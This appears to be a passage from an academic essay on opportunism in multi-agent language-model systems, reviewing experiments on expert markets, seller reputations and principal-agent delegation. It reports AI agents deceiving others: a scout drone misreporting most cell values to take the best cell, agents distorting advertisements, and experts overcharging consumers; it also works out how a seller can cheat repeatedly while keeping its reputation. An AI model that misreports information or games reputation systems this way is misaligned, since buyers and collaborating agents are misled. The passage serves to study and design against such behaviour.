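Letting consumers recognise experts also had only small and mixed effects. In theory it should have none, because an expert has no reputation to protect in the last round, so consumers expect it to cheat then. That leaves it with nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In experiments with people, reputation and verifiability have had more reliable benefits. One difficulty is that a consumer remembers only its own visits and can recognise cheating from its own results only when a treatment fails.

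The experts with no stated objective are the best evidence that a language model will exploit private information without being told to. But their instructions described a game with payoffs, and a model may respond to that description as if asked to earn as much as possible.

### Sellers that describe their own goods

Another experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* studies false descriptions. Two drones, a scout and a follower, collect points from a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. The scout sees all the values and tells the follower what four candidate cells are worth. The follower picks one, then the scout picks one of the others. Their instructions are to put the team's score first and their own second.

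In eight trials of four rounds each, the scout misreported 72 of 128 values, and at least 37.5 per cent in every trial. In one round the cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The scout described the best cell as worth 0 and the second-best as worth 2, so the follower took the second-best and the scout kept the best. (The paper prints this run twice, with the true and reported values exchanged. These figures follow the version that fits its discussion.)

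The two drones collected 3 points between them whether or not the scout lied, so the lie only moved a point from the follower to the scout. Under a strict ordering of values like Luo's, lying is the scout's best choice, because both options are equally good for the team and its own score breaks the tie. A designer who adds "and maximise your own score" as a minor aim may not expect it to produce lies in more than half of the reports.

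An agent can also publish a false description without knowing that it is false. In an advertising experiment in the same paper, an engineer agent summarised a technical report, a designer agent wrote an advertisement from the summary, and a manager agent polished the advertisement without seeing the report or the summary. The researchers tested five products three times each and had GPT-5 score how far the advertisement departed from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The products' average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of the 61 distortions they classified, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations.

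One report warned against taking a phone to the beach or the pool, but the final advertisement recommended the phone to adventurers without the warning. The designer had read about the limits on using it near water, but the manager had not. The manager did not know it was misleading anyone, so it does not meet Luo's definition of an opportunist, even though a buyer who ruins the phone in the sea loses just as much as if the manager had known.

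*Agent Bazaar* (2026) sets up a market in which reputations are supposed to discourage false descriptions. Sellers know the quality q of their goods and write the descriptions. A buyer learns q only after the purchase and gains q × 50,000 dollars minus the price. Buyers then vote on whether the description was accurate, and a seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. One deceptive participant can control several sellers with separate reputations.

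These rules limit cheating but don't prevent it. If every buyer votes accurately, a seller that cheats on every fifth sale keeps a reputation of 80 per cent indefinitely. If buyers avoid sellers below 75 per cent, a seller with a perfect record can cheat three times in a row before losing its customers, and a participant that owns five such sellers can cheat fifteen times. If each victim pays 40,000 for goods with a quality of 0.2, worth 10,000, the victims lose a total of 450,000. The market's manager would therefore need to find out which sellers have the same owner.

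### Delegation to agents with their own aims

In many systems, a supervising agent divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies the economic theory of delegation to these systems. Two problems arise when an agent's aims differ from those of the principal, who delegates the task. In adverse selection, the agent hides what it knows before it gets the task, as the seller of a bad car does in Akerlof's used-car market. In moral hazard, the agent acts after getting the task in ways the principal cannot see.

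The paper gives three reasons why a supervisor knows less than its sub-agents. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so a sub-agent may have read things that the supervisor has not. The supervisor cannot predict a sub-agent's behavior from its numerical parameters. And a sub-agent's explanation of a decision may leave out the reasoning that produced it.

The paper illustrates the economists' remedy with a gold mine. A worker finds gold worth 2,000 with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he does not, and otherwise finds gold worth 500. The owner sees what the worker finds but not how hard he works. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to work hard, so the owner pays nothing and expects to earn 1,000. With a bonus of 100 for the larger find, the worker's expected pay is 67 if he works hard and 33 if he does not. He works hard if the effort costs him no more than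 33, and the owner's expected profit then rises to about 1,433.

One objection is that a language model has no use for a wage. A bonus changes its behaviour only if its training or instructions make it pursue bonuses, and someone who can arrange that may be able to give it the right aim directly, which an employer cannot do with a worker. Erlei and Meub's results support the objection, since changing the experts' aims almost eliminated cheating, while verifiability and reputation had little effect.

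The principal-agent paper's answer is that models can acquire unintended goals in training. In a market, another, simpler answer is that the owner of an expert agent writes its instructions, and the manager usually has no say in them. An owner has little reason to choose an agent that serves customers at a loss, but might choose an honest one if customers could see its instructions. Erlei and Meub mention earlier work in which well-meaning human experts outcompeted selfish ones by delegating to a language model with a published objective.

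*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that warnings and appeals to fairness often fail to stop exploitation that the environment still rewards. This is compatible with Erlei and Meub's expert-market results, because they replaced the agent's aim, which a warning leaves in place.

Another objection is that incentives cannot explain every bad report. The manager in the advertising experiment passed on false claims because it had never seen the facts. A bonus for honesty would not have helped it correct them, though giving it the original report might have.

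The theory is more useful for choosing rules. Under liability, experts cannot leave a problem uncured, which fits the principal-agent paper's advice to restrict the possible outcomes. Liability also brought consumers into the market whatever the experts' aims. Verifiability restricts what experts may charge, but it prevents cheating only if consumers infer the experts' incentives from prices, and these consumers did not. A manager who cannot rely on buyers' reasoning therefore has reason to prefer rules like liability where she can enforce them.

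*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a remedy for agents that exaggerate their abilities when offering to take on tasks. As with Akerlof's used cars, buyers cannot trust such claims without checking them. The remedy adds a layer of tests, costly signals and reputations to the protocols that connect agents. It should separate reliable agents from unreliable ones if an agent loses more by keeping up a false claim than it gains from the claim. The same condition applies to a fine. Nobody yet knows how large the loss must be, because the system still has to be built and measured.

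### Whether the informed supplier is an opportunist

In the bargaining experiment, the supplier does not exploit a fact about the product, as the seller of a cracked cup does. It has learned the purchaser's secret. Let L stand for "the purchaser's limit is 120". Both agents know L, but the purchaser does not know that the supplier knows it:

```
K_supplier L  ∧  K_purchaser L  ∧  ¬K_purchaser K_supplier L
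```

The asymmetry in Luo's definition concerns the effects of the deal, so this one does not yet meet it. A purchaser that pays 85 for something worth 120 to it is 35 better off, so the deal demotes its value only if we choose that value carefully. Suppose its value is "I have not given the supplier more than half of the gain". A price of 85 in block A makes this false. The supplier can work this out because it knows both the cost and the limit, but the purchaser cannot because it does not know the cost. The table compares this case with one in which an expert gives the cheap treatment for a serious problem and charges 3.

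| Part of Luo's definition | Supplier that knows the limit | Expert that undertreats |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent loses | Only if its value concerns its share of the gain | Yes, it pays 3 and still has the problem |
| The informed agent knows this | Yes, if it has the same idea of a fair share | Yes, from the diagnosis |
| The other agent does not | Yes, it does not know the cost | Yes, it does not know which problem it has |
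| The informed agent knows that the other does not | Not tested | Follows from the rules of the game |
| The informed agent intends to gain | Its instructions tell it to | Its instructions tell it to in one condition |

The expert market fits the definition much better than the bargaining study does, although the bargaining study was designed to measure the exploitation of private information. The bargaining study's results also fit its own formal definition poorly. That definition requires an agent to gain from its information while collective welfare falls. If we measure welfare by the total gain, every deal produces 80, so a higher price does not reduce welfare. Welfare falls when negotiations fail, but then the supplier gains nothing. The paper's verbal definition avoids this problem because it also counts harm to another agent.

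### Inferring values and knowledge from behaviour

Luo's theory starts from a list of values, but researchers see only what an agent does. A supplier that knows the purchaser's limit is 120 and sells at 85 might care about fairness, might care only about profit but fear losing the deal, or might bargain badly. To distinguish the first two explanations, researchers could let the supplier name a price that the purchaser must accept if it is below 120. A supplier that cares only about profit would ask for 119, and one that wants an equal split would ask for 80.

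Even behaviour that seems pointless can fit some set of values. In the repeated markets, experts instructed to avoid inequality often gave the expensive treatment for minor problems. If such an expert charges 8, it gains 6 and the consumer gains 2 with the cheap treatment, while both gain 2 with the expensive one. Choosing the expensive treatment leaves the expert 4 worse off and doesn't help the consumer, but it makes their gains equal. Without further tests, we cannot tell whether the expert was trying to equalise the gains or misunderstood the task.

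The merchant agents in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) allow another test. Each merchant revises a product listing over several rounds and sees both the product's true features and those it has published. Its instructions are to maximise long-run sales, which depend on a star rating. They say that leaving out a rival's attractive features loses buyers, but not that inventing features lowers the rating. A merchant that is nevertheless honest from the first round may value honesty itself, while one that becomes honest only after losing stars behaves as we would expect of an agent that values only sales.

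Knowledge is easier to control than values, because researchers decide what to tell each agent. But an agent may ignore something it has read, so they also need to check whether the information affects its behaviour. Ward and colleagues test for belief by comparing what an agent does with what it would do after learning the truth. Similarly, researchers could tell some suppliers that the purchaser is unaware of the leak and others that it has found out, and keep everything else the same. If the opening prices did not differ, there would be no sign that the supplier takes the purchaser's ignorance into account. Luo's definition would then be stricter than necessary for predicting this supplier's prices.

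The expert markets also cast doubt on epistemic logic's assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know. GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, yet its consumer agents did not act on what the prices implied. This weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy, which relies on buyers drawing every conclusion from a new fact at once, as they do in the possible-worlds model. A manager might have to tell buyers like these that an expert earns more from the cheap treatment, instead of publishing the expert's prices and costs.
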